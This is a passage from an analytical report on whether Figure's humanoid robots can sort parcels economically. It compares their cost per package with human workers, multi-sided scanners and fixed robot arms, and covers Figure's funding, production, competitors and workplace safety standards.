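cost per package = (N × P/L + I/L + M + S) ÷ Q + e × h

| Input | Segreto | Cautious case | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, robots per station | 2 | 3 | battery data; Figure used three |
| P, price per robot | $50,000 | $100,000 | guess |
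| L, working life | 5 years | 3 years | guess |
| I, installation | none | $50,000 | guess |
| M, maintenance, energy and software per year | $20,000 | $30,000 | general industry estimates |
| S, supervision | no separate attendant | one attendant per ten stations, $40 an hour | guess, using Figure's advertised pay |
| Planned hours per year | 8,760 (nonstop) | 4,992 (16 hours a day, six days a week) | depends on the site |
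| Packages per hour | 1,248 | 998 | Figure's own belt; 20% lower |
| e, share of labels unread | 0 | 5% | results from the older Figure 02 |
| h, cost of handling an unread label | not counted | 14 cents | a supplier's example |

Q, the number of packages per year, is the planned hours times the hourly rate, less 4% for repairs in both cases.

By Segreto's numbers, two robots cost $20,000 a year over their lifetime and another $20,000 a year to run. They handle 10.5 million packages a year, so each package costs 0.38 cents. Segreto assumes a human worker costs $200 per eight-hour shift, including benefits, so staffing the station around the clock costs $219,000 a year.

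The 2.2 cents for human labour is slightly too high because Segreto deducts breaks from Aimé Gérard's rate of 1,292 packages an hour, which already allows for them. At Gérard's likely pace between breaks, a worker would handle about 9,900 packages per shift, at 2.0 cents each. Most workers are probably slower. At 900 packages an hour, the Postal Service's target for a station, labour would cost 2.8 cents a package.

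### What Figure has said about price

Figure does not appear to have published a price for commercial customers. Segreto's $50,000 is the top of a range of outside estimates. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, but calculating a price from that requires the predecessor's cost.

Reported lease rates suggest a cheaper robot. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who visited Figure in early 2026, wrote in Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot* that a $20,000 robot would lease for about $300 a month. By May the rate had doubled. In *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (Durden, 2026), Adcock offers households a Figure 03 for "something like $600 a month". The research firm Sacra puts the commercial rate at roughly $1,000 per robot per month, including maintenance and software, but Figure has not confirmed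 this.

At the household rate of $1,000 a month each, two robots would cost $24,000 a year, or 0.23 cents per package. That rate is a poor guide to commercial prices, because a robot that does laundry and dishes may work a few hours a day, while each of two robots sharing a nonstop belt would work twelve.

That workload also makes the five-year life doubtful. It amounts to about 22,000 hours per robot, and Segreto acknowledges that no humanoid has been shown to last that long. Manufacturers rate the compact gears in such robots' joints for 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Segreto's running costs include a reserve for replacing the gears, but Figure's robots ran for only 1,250 hours in total at BMW.

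Energy adds little to the cost. At the power draw implied by the battery's runtime, a station would use under $1,000 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than 0.01 cents per package.

### Supervision and unread labels

Figure's *Humanoid Robot Operator*, a job advertisement, offers $28 an hour for people who test robots and support field operations. With benefits, that comes to about $40 an hour. Simplify's *Figure AI* lists a November 2026 headline about an overnight supervisor's job at up to $45 an hour. Much of this work may be testing and data collection, so the advertisements show what an attendant might earn but not how many attendants a customer would need.

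*Barcode reading between the lines* (Koomen, 2023) assumes that an unread label takes 20 seconds of manual handling. Koomen is an engineer at Prime Vision, which sells software to reduce such rejects. At $25 an hour, 20 seconds of labor costs 14 cents, as much as handling 36 packages with Segreto's robots would. A robot that is cheap to run can therefore become expensive if it makes a modest number of mistakes.

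The next table starts from Segreto's 0.38 cents and changes one assumption at a time to its cautious value.

| Change | Cents per package |
|---|---|
| 20% lower speed, a third robot, installation, or higher running costs | 0.48 each |
| Three-year life | 0.51 |
| $100,000 per robot | 0.57 |
| 16 hours a day, six days a week | 0.67 |
| One attendant per ten stations | 0.72 |
| 5% of labels unread | 1.08 |

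Unread labels increase the cost most, nearly tripling it, but none of these changes alone raises it to the 2.0 cents for a worker as fast as Gérard. If the robots needed more supervision, with one attendant for every two stations, their cost would rise to 2.05 cents, eliminating the saving.

Under all the cautious assumptions, the station costs about $167,000 a year and handles 4.8 million packages, which is 3.5 cents per package. Unread labels add 0.7 cents, for a total of 4.2 cents. Even if human workers misplaced as many labels, they would be cheaper, at 2.7 cents per package for someone working at Gérard's pace.

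Segreto's own bear case is much milder, at about 1.2 cents. It triples the price of the robots and makes them 20% slower, but still assumes they work around the clock for five years with no attendant and no unread labels.

Working hours matter most in the cautious case, because the cost of expensive robots has to be spread over many packages. Running the robots nonstop would cut the 4.2 cents to 2.9, while halving their price would cut it to 3.1. Many sites can't keep machines running that long. In spring 2023, the US Postal Service used 23% of its sorters of one type for seven days a month or less, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (2023). The auditors blamed a shortage of packages at those sites, although managers disputed the auditors' method of identifying underused machines.

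### Scanners that read any side

A parcel centre can avoid most of the cost of misplaced labels by reading more sides of each package. Koomen describes an array of five cameras around the conveyor as typical. Basler, a camera manufacturer, says that with six-sided scanning, parcels can lie on the belt in any orientation. The underside is the hardest side to read because the belt covers it. Keyence's *Complete Solutions for the Logistics Industry* describes a reader that works through conveyor gaps as narrow as 5 millimetres.

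Suppliers report read rates above 99% for such systems. Cognex gives that figure for a scanning tunnel with as few as four readers, and BEUMER Group, which makes sorting systems, gives it for parcels with valid labels moving at up to 3 metres per second. The best barcode success rate Figure has published for its robots is about 95%, and even a correctly placed label may be too damaged to read. VITRONIC, another scanner supplier, calls even a 98% read rate "extremely expensive". All these companies sell scanners, but cutting unread labels from 5% to 1% at Segreto's nonstop station would indeed save about $58,000 a year, more than the robots cost in that model.

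Keyence notes that soft packaging wrinkles and bends labels, so patting bags flat could help even with extra cameras. BEUMER Group says that about 5% of parcels reach sorting hubs without enough data to sort them, and neither a scanner nor a robot that only turns packages can supply the missing data.

The Postal Service already has a sorter that doesn't need anyone to turn packages. FreightWaves' *USPS installs speedy, next-gen package sorting machines* describes one in Dulles, Virginia, that tips containers of parcels onto a conveyor, reads them with a six-sided camera system and handles 7,000 packages an hour. Matching that rate would take nearly six of Figure's stations, which would only feed packages to a sorter. Automating the job Figure demonstrated can still leave other manual work. At a much larger sorter in Arizona, which handles up to 50,000 packages an hour, employees spread packages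 across the belts with long sticks.

### Arms without legs

A robot arm bolted to the floor can load packages where they still have to go onto a sorter one at a time. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that supplies cameras and software for such arms, held its own livestream in May 2026, which just over 950 people watched. Its system made 19,784 picks in eight hours, one every 1.45 seconds, according to Robotics & Automation News. That is twice the pace of Figure's robots.

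| System | Packages per hour | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoids | 1,248 | average over 200 hours |
| ABB, Robotic Parcel Inductor | up to 1,500 | peak |
| Plus One, one arm | 1,200 to 2,100 | typical range |
| INDUCT, two arms | 1,600 to 2,000 | rated range |
| Plus One InductOne, two arms | 2,200 to 2,300 | sustained rate |
| Plus One livestream | about 2,480 | average over 8 hours |

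The range for one arm comes from Plus One Robotics' *High Speed Parcel Induction*. When the company launched its two-arm model, it said that a single arm usually reaches only about 1,600, so the livestream system probably had two arms. The comparison with Figure is also uneven because picking up a parcel and setting it down is quicker than turning it to find the label.

Fixed arms can handle labels too. Plus One says its arm can show a parcel's underside to a scanner while carrying it, or flip the parcel so the label faces up. New Equipment Digest's *INDUCT AI-Powered Robotic Workcell* describes two arms paired with scanners that read barcodes in any orientation. ABB's *Robotic Parcel Inductor* claims a picking accuracy above 99.5%, but that doesn't measure how many labels a scanner can read. Plus One gave no error rate for its livestream.

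These machines have a far longer record than Figure's robots. FedEx installed four at its Memphis centre in March 2020, according to Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* (2023). In April 2026, Plus One Robotics (2026) announced that its robots had passed two billion picks, half of them in the previous two years. At that rate, they match Figure's 200-hour total about every four and a half hours, although some of the robots unload pallets.

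Plus One's arms also get remote help. When the software can't choose a parcel, it sends a picture to a person, who selects one within seconds. The company offers this help around the clock and advertises it as part of the product. A customer can accept such help if one person covers many robots, so occasional remote assistance would not by itself make Figure's robots uneconomic.

None of these suppliers gives a price for its arms, but Segreto's model can be used to estimate a break-even price for a fixed machine. A two-arm machine that sustains 2,250 packages an hour would replace 1.8 of Figure's stations, which together would cost about $72,000 a year. If the fixed machine lasted five years and cost $20,000 a year to run, it would be cheaper than the stations at any purchase price below about $260,000. With a ten-year life, the limit would be about $520,000.

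Whole sorters cost much more. The Postal Service's 21 underused machines cost $38.3 million, or about $1.8 million each. The USPS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported a cost of $141 million for 33 of the larger sorters with five feeding stations, or about $4.3 million each. These prices include scanning, conveyors and bins, so they can't be compared directly with the price of a robot that only feeds packages.

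Humanoids could take over only part of the work at the smaller sorter. The Postal Service recommends five workers for each one, two to load packages and three to empty the bins. Two of Figure's stations would supply 2,496 packages an hour, just under the sorter's target of 2,500, but the sorter would still need the three workers at the bins. Simpler machines can also help with loading. At one site, a mechanical dumper and a feeder belt raised the average from 2,166 packages an hour to 2,578.

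Marco Walther, a hobbyist who replied to Timm's notes on the first day of Figure's stream, suggested mounting robot upper bodies on both sides of the belt, with four fixed cameras above. He expected this design to almost double the output and need no batteries. X Square Robot's legless machine sorted faster than Figure's robots, which supports the idea.

Removing the legs and batteries would save less than Walther's argument implies if robots are as cheap as Segreto assumes. With mains power, one robot could cover the station instead of two, which would save $10,000 a year, or about 0.1 cents per package, but no second robot could take over after a breakdown. In the cautious case, replacing three humanoids with one mounted robot at the same price per robot would save about $67,000 a year.

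### What legs are good for

Karim Virani replied to Walther that the robot was meant for the next place in the line, where nobody has installed a machine and "the temporary human has called in sick". This is the best argument for a humanoid, because a robot that can walk to another job may still be useful when its belt is idle, unlike a fixed arm.

If a belt ran for only one eight-hour shift, six days a week, Segreto's pair of robots would cost 1.3 cents per package, not counting the cost of mistakes. If the robots spent a second shift on equally valuable work elsewhere, sorting would account for only half their cost.

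Being able to move around doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a machine, though. The Postal Service's driverless vehicles can also move around a building, but it used 46% of them less than once a day on average in 2022, according to FreightWaves' *Automation underperforming for US Postal Service, watchdog says*. The auditors estimated that labour savings fell $105 million short. A humanoid needs other jobs it can already do well, and Helix 2.5's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is too low for most paid work.

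Humanoid makers also argue that customers don't have to rebuild a site to use their robots. In Sacra's *Humanoids Replace One Job At A Time*, Sankaet Pathak, head of the humanoid company Foundation, contrasts humanoids with industrial robots that need retrofits of 12 to 18 months. The difference can be smaller in practice. The Postal Service built its entire Dulles sorter inside the existing building in under seven months, while Figure's first customer job took 12 months to set up. Figure said its second took 30 days, which would be an advantage if it became normal. Figure hasn't published how long its robots take to reach full speed and accuracy, which also matters.

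Some manufacturers offer a compromise. The upper body of Apptronik's Apollo can sit on legs, wheels or a pedestal, according to Sacra's *Specialists Win Early Deployments*. A customer could use a pedestal at a busy belt and wheels where the robot has to move between stations on a flat floor. Legs then make sense only where the robot has to handle steps or other obstacles, or needs a more human range of movement.

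### Choosing between them

For a large centre with steady traffic, especially a new one, the best choice is usually a mechanical feeder and a scanner that reads several sides of each package, so nobody has to turn it. The equipment costs more at the start, but the centre can spread that cost over many millions of packages a year.

A centre that already has a good sorter but still feeds it by hand should first consider fixed arms. They suit a station that will stay busy in the same place for years. If the scanner reads only one side of each parcel and there is no room for more cameras, the centre needs an arm that can flip parcels, or a mounted robot upper body with hands.

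A humanoid is the better purchase when no single job would keep a fixed machine busy, but several jobs together would fill most of the day. It also has to do those jobs with few mistakes and little supervision. A short lease could make sense for a seasonal peak or a building the company will soon leave, provided setup takes weeks rather than months. A person is still likely to cost less where the work is irregular and full of exceptions.

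Segreto also calls a belt sorter or other fixed automation "probably the better price-for-performance bet" for the livestream task, despite calculating a payback time of only six months for the humanoids.

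## Production, customers and competitors in 2026

Figure announced a $39 billion valuation in September 2025, eight months before the livestream, along with more than $1 billion of committed capital. Parkway Venture Capital led the funding round, and the other investors included the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield. The livestream might have raised the valuation afterwards, won customers or prompted rivals to respond.

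### Figure's money

Investors valued Figure far above its American rivals. Asplund, in *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*, puts Apptronik at $5 billion. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, reported that Agility agreed in June 2026 to a merger valuing it at $2.5 billion. That is nearly 1,400 times Agility's 2025 sales of $1.8 million. Figure does not appear to have published its revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate the same ratio for it.

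Such prices only make sense if the market becomes enormous. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion. It also quotes doubters, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful.

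Two days into the livestream, according to The Star, Adcock said that Figure had more than $1 billion in cash and that data and manufacturing capacity held it back more than capital did. In September, Koetsier (2026), in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, put the total Figure had ever raised at $1.9 billion. Koetsier reported that the company had over $2 billion in cash by early November. That is more than it had raised by September, despite four years of spending, so Figure probably received a large sum during the autumn.

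Nvidia may have supplied some of the money. In October, The Information reported that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026). The report relied on one unnamed person and did not say the companies had reached a deal.

The deal under discussion would have had Nvidia invest at a valuation of about $38 billion before the new money, slightly less than Figure's $39 billion valuation after its 2025 round. If the report is right, the livestream and a year of rising production had not made investors value Figure more highly.

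Figure's largest known commitment is a computing agreement with the cloud company Nscale. According to Modern Robotics, the agreement is worth $3.5 billion, could grow beyond $6 billion and could include up to 100,000 Nvidia chips from the second half of 2027. At the unconfirmed commercial rate of $1,000 per robot per month, Figure would have to lease about 290,000 robots for a year to take in $3.5 billion, not counting the cost of the robots. It will almost certainly need more investment before it reaches that scale.

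Nvidia has invested in both Figure and Nscale, and it sells the chips in this arrangement. The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) reports that the robots also use Nvidia processors. Some of any money Nvidia puts into Figure would therefore come back to it as sales, so its investment is weaker evidence of demand for humanoids than money from a warehouse company would be.

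### From factory capacity to paid work

A factory's capacity is the number of robots it could make in a year if everything ran as planned, and it usually builds far fewer. Some of those robots stay with the maker, and some that reach customers spend months in trials before anyone pays for their work. Figure's own numbers show that these gaps can be wide.

In October 2025, Figure said that the first production line at its factory, BotQ, would be able to make up to 12,000 robots a year, and that it aimed to make 100,000 over four years. In November 2026, Adcock put the factory's full rate at about 40,000 a year and said that Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus, according to Modern Robotics. Earlier that month, Koetsier reported that Figure had made its 1,000th Figure 03.

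| What the number describes | Figure 03 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | 12,000 a year | October 2025 |
| Announced capacity | about 40,000 a year | November 2026 |
| Stated production rate | 60 to 70 a week (3,100 to 3,600 a year) | May 2026 |
| Robots built | at least 1,000 | early November 2026 |
| Robots on Figure's own campus | well over 1,000 | November 2026 |
| Robots delivered to customers | not published | |
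| Robots doing paid work | not published | |

The number of robots on campus is about as large as the number built, so customers probably had only a small share of them. Figure wrote in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that robots "shipped from BotQ" go to internal research, data collection, housework development and commercial development, so a robot can count as shipped without leaving the company.

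Koetsier, in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, estimated that Figure shipped about 150 robots in 2025, then 60 in February 2026, 120 in March and possibly 240 in April. Koetsier calls these deliveries in the title, but many of the robots may have gone to Figure's own engineers.

Figure said it had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, which it called a 24-fold improvement. At one an hour, the line would make 168 robots a week if it ran around the clock. It would take 60 to 70 hours to make the 60 to 70 a week that Adcock reported, which is roughly ten times the seven a week made at the earlier rate.

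Figure also does not seem to have kept up that rate. At 60 to 70 robots a week, it would have built 1,500 to 1,750 between Adcock's statement on 15 May and the November announcement, on top of those it already had. It would have passed 1,000 by early September at the latest. Production probably slowed over the summer, though Figure may instead have waited two months to mention the milestone. That is less likely because "well over a thousand" would be an oddly modest description of 2,000 robots. Even so, 1,000 humanoids is a large fleet for an American company.

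Quality control was still improving when Figure described the production line, with just over 80% of robots passing the final inspection the first time. Each robot went through more than 80 functional tests and a "burn-in" in which it squatted, jogged and did shoulder presses thousands of times. Burn-in exposes parts that would fail early, so it may have helped the livestream robots get through their first 40 to 67 hours at the belt, but it can't show how a robot will behave after several thousand hours.

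Figure retired the Figure 02 in September 2026. The company said that maintaining the older robots no longer made sense as the number of Figure 03s grew, and that dismantling the old ones would delay the Figure 04. According to Koetsier, the Figure 04's design was complete by November. A customer who expects to use a Figure 03 for five years has reason to ask how long Figure will supply parts for it. If the customer leases the robot, Figure bears more of the risk that parts will become unavailable.

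### How many humanoids the world's makers shipped

Chinese companies ship far more humanoids than American ones, but market researchers disagree about the totals. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reported that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

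Counts differ even for a single company. IDC estimates that AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped over 8,600 humanoids, while Counterpoint estimates about 9,700. Differing definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, a Chinese company that makes a two-armed factory robot on wheels. A count limited to robots with legs would be lower.

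Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in that half-year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Depending on which of the three worldwide totals is used, that leaves at most 570 to 750 robots for all makers outside China combined. Koetsier's estimates for Figure add up to 420 robots for February to April alone. Either Figure made more than half of the humanoids shipped by non-Chinese companies, or the researchers left out robots that Figure kept for itself.

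In Counterpoint's breakdown, only 5% of the 22,000 robots shipped, or about 1,100, went to warehousing and logistics. Some of those were probably still in trials. Entertainment, research, education and data collection together took more than 60% of shipments, guiding visitors and helping in shops about 19%, and manufacturing 13%.

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, and most of the growth came from robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Robots rented to perform at theme parks are doing paid work, but their success isn't evidence that a humanoid can sort parcels at a profit.

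### Figure and eight competitors

AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Dividing that by 9,700 robots gives about $31,000 each, a rough upper estimate of the average price because the revenue may include services and other products. Unitree, another Chinese maker, earned a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months. It also sells four-legged robots, so the profit doesn't come only from humanoids.

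HumanoidMegaHub reported that AgiBot's share of the market fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8% in the third quarter, while UBTech rose to third place. AgiBot lost share mainly because other companies grew. It still shipped about 4,600 robots in the quarter, close to its earlier average of 4,850.

Tesla has the largest gap between plans and sales. Asplund gives Tesla's 2026 target as 50,000 to 100,000 Optimus robots at under $20,000 each. By October, Elon Musk was saying public sales were possible by the end of 2027, according to *Media Monitor*. Tesla may use some robots in its own factories before then, but it does not appear to have published how many it has built.

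The Norwegian-American company 1X sells directly to households. They can preorder its NEO robot for $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home*. Sacra expects such robots to come with remote help from people. Boston Dynamics, which is mostly owned by the carmaker Hyundai, said in January 2026 that it had committed that year's supply of its Atlas humanoid to Hyundai and Google DeepMind.

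In the table, a dash means that there is no clear public figure or name.

| Company and robot | Built or shipped | Named customers | Main work | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, Figure 03 | at least 1,000 built (November 2026) | BMW, Catalyst Brands | development, parts sequencing, warehouse work | about $1,000 a month, unconfirmed | Koetsier, Sacra |
| Tesla, Optimus | — | — | development | as low as $20,000, a prediction (October 2026) | *Media Monitor* |
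| Agility, Digit | about 75 in use, an estimate (mid-2026) | GXO, Schaeffler, Toyota, Mercado Libre (June 2026) | moving totes | — | New Market Pitch, O'Brien |
| Apptronik, Apollo | — | GXO, subject to trials (November 2026) | warehouse trials | — | Robotics & Automation News |
| Boston Dynamics, Atlas | — | Hyundai, Google DeepMind (January 2026) | factory work, research | — | the company |
| 1X, NEO | — | households, by preorder | housework | $20,000 or $499 a month | Sacra |
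| Unitree, mainly the G1 | over 7,000 shipped (first half of 2026) | — | research and education | from $16,000 at the G1's launch (2024) | 杨 |
| AgiBot, several models | about 9,700 shipped (first half of 2026) | Longcheer, Joyson Electronics (August 2026) | entertainment, guiding, some factory work | — | 杨 |
| UBTech, Walker S and others | about 1,000 shipped (first half of 2026) | — | car and electronics factories | — | 杨 |

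Figure is a small producer by units shipped. AgiBot shipped almost ten times as many robots in six months as Figure had reported building by November. But shipments are a poor measure of useful work. Agility ranks near the bottom by number of robots, yet it has reported more than 65,000 hours of operation. Figure has not published a total for the Figure 03.

UBTech raised its forecast for Walker S shipments in 2026 to 5,000, up from a range of 2,000 to 3,000, after delivering only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. GXO and Apptronik are aiming for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, or an average of 250 a year, if every trial succeeds. GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, so it could presumably stop more easily if they perform badly.

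Agility's stock market listing on 5 November and the related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The company said it would use the money to fulfil orders, expand deployments and build more robots. As a listed company, it will also have to report its revenue regularly, so investors will be able to see whether its nine customer sites bring in more than the small sales of 2025.

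### What the livestream changed

The livestream's clearest effect was on a rival's demonstration. X Square Robot's parcel-sorting stream in August had a target of 1,248 parcels an hour, exactly Figure's average, so Figure had in effect set a benchmark for the task. The result didn't help the case for humanoids, because X Square's machine had no legs and beat the target by 46%.

Plus One Robotics also streamed its robots for eight hours in May, the length Figure had originally planned. Eight hours is a normal shift, and there is no report that either company copied the other. Jonathan Hurst responded to Figure's stream by saying that Agility had done "that two years ago", but his remark didn't lead to a comparable public test of Digit.

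The stream's link to new contracts is much weaker. Catalyst Brands announced its partnership with Figure five days after the stream ended. Large companies seldom agree to a warehouse project that quickly, so the talks had probably begun earlier. Brookfield also has stakes in both companies. The stream may have reassured Catalyst's managers, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

The 200-hour demonstration of warehouse work was not enough to bring Figure into GXO's expansion plans. In the autumn, GXO announced expansions with Agility and Apptronik, though it may have had good reasons unrelated to Figure, such as its existing contracts.

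There is no clear sign that the livestream affected investment either. The report of Nvidia's talks did not mention the stream, and the price was almost the same as before. The increase in production started too early to be a result of the livestream. Figure was already making 60 to 70 robots a week while the stream was running, with money it had raised the previous year.

Figure put its main public effort into housework, the subject of its largest published trial after the stream. In November, Adcock said he hoped, but did not promise, that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months. The number of people contributing recordings of household and other human activity to the company grew from just over 90,000 a week in September to 210,000 a week by November. More recordings could eventually help with parcels too, but Figure doesn't appear to have announced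 a parcel carrier as a customer.

The stream could still have had commercial value. Companies rarely explain in public why they chose a supplier, and a parcel centre operator that first contacted Figure in May could still be planning a pilot in December, because seven months is a short time in this business. GXO took about seven months to go from its first Digit trial to a commercial agreement, and nearly three years to announce its next sites.

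### Safety rules for work beside people

The livestream tested the robots' work at a belt but did not test their safety around people. The risk to people is easy to underestimate because the robot moves slowly. A 61 kg Figure 03 walking at its top speed of 1.2 metres per second has about 44 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules, roughly eleven times as much.

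Safety rules for industrial robots have mostly dealt with machines that cannot fall. The main international standard, ISO 10218, requires a robot's installer to assess the risks of the whole workplace. The installer can separate people from the robot with a barrier, make the robot slow down or stop when someone approaches, or limit how hard it can press or strike. Stopping a robot arm that is bolted to the floor and cutting its power usually makes it safe, but a standing humanoid collapses if it loses power.

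For this reason, ISO's robotics committee began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Such a standard has to address questions such as how a robot should stop without falling and how far people should stay from one that might fall, which hardly arise for a fixed arm. The United States has no workplace regulation specifically for humanoids, so employers have to assess each installation under their general duty to protect workers and the existing rules for machinery.

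Agility is trying to remove the barriers with its next model, Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026 (Agility Robotics, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). "Cooperatively safe" is the company's description, so a customer would still need to have the robot assessed in its own building. According to EconoTimes, GXO's new sites in North Carolina and Tennessee will start with the current Digit 4 and move to Digit 5 later. People there will probably have to keep their distance from the robots at first.

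Barriers also weaken the best economic argument for legs, which is that a robot can walk from one job to another. A humanoid that has to stay inside a fenced cell can't do that unless the employer also fences the route or clears people from it.

In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and would disprove his allegations in court. Modern Robotics reported that no court had tested the claims at trial as of early December 2026.

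The lawsuit doesn't show that the Figure 03 is unsafe. The robot's foam and soft coverings may reduce some injuries, but foam over a joint does little when the whole robot falls on someone. Before putting people beside it, a parcel centre would need measurements of its contact forces, its falls per thousand hours and how it responds to emergency stops at different points in its stride. Figure does not appear to have published any of these for the Figure 03.
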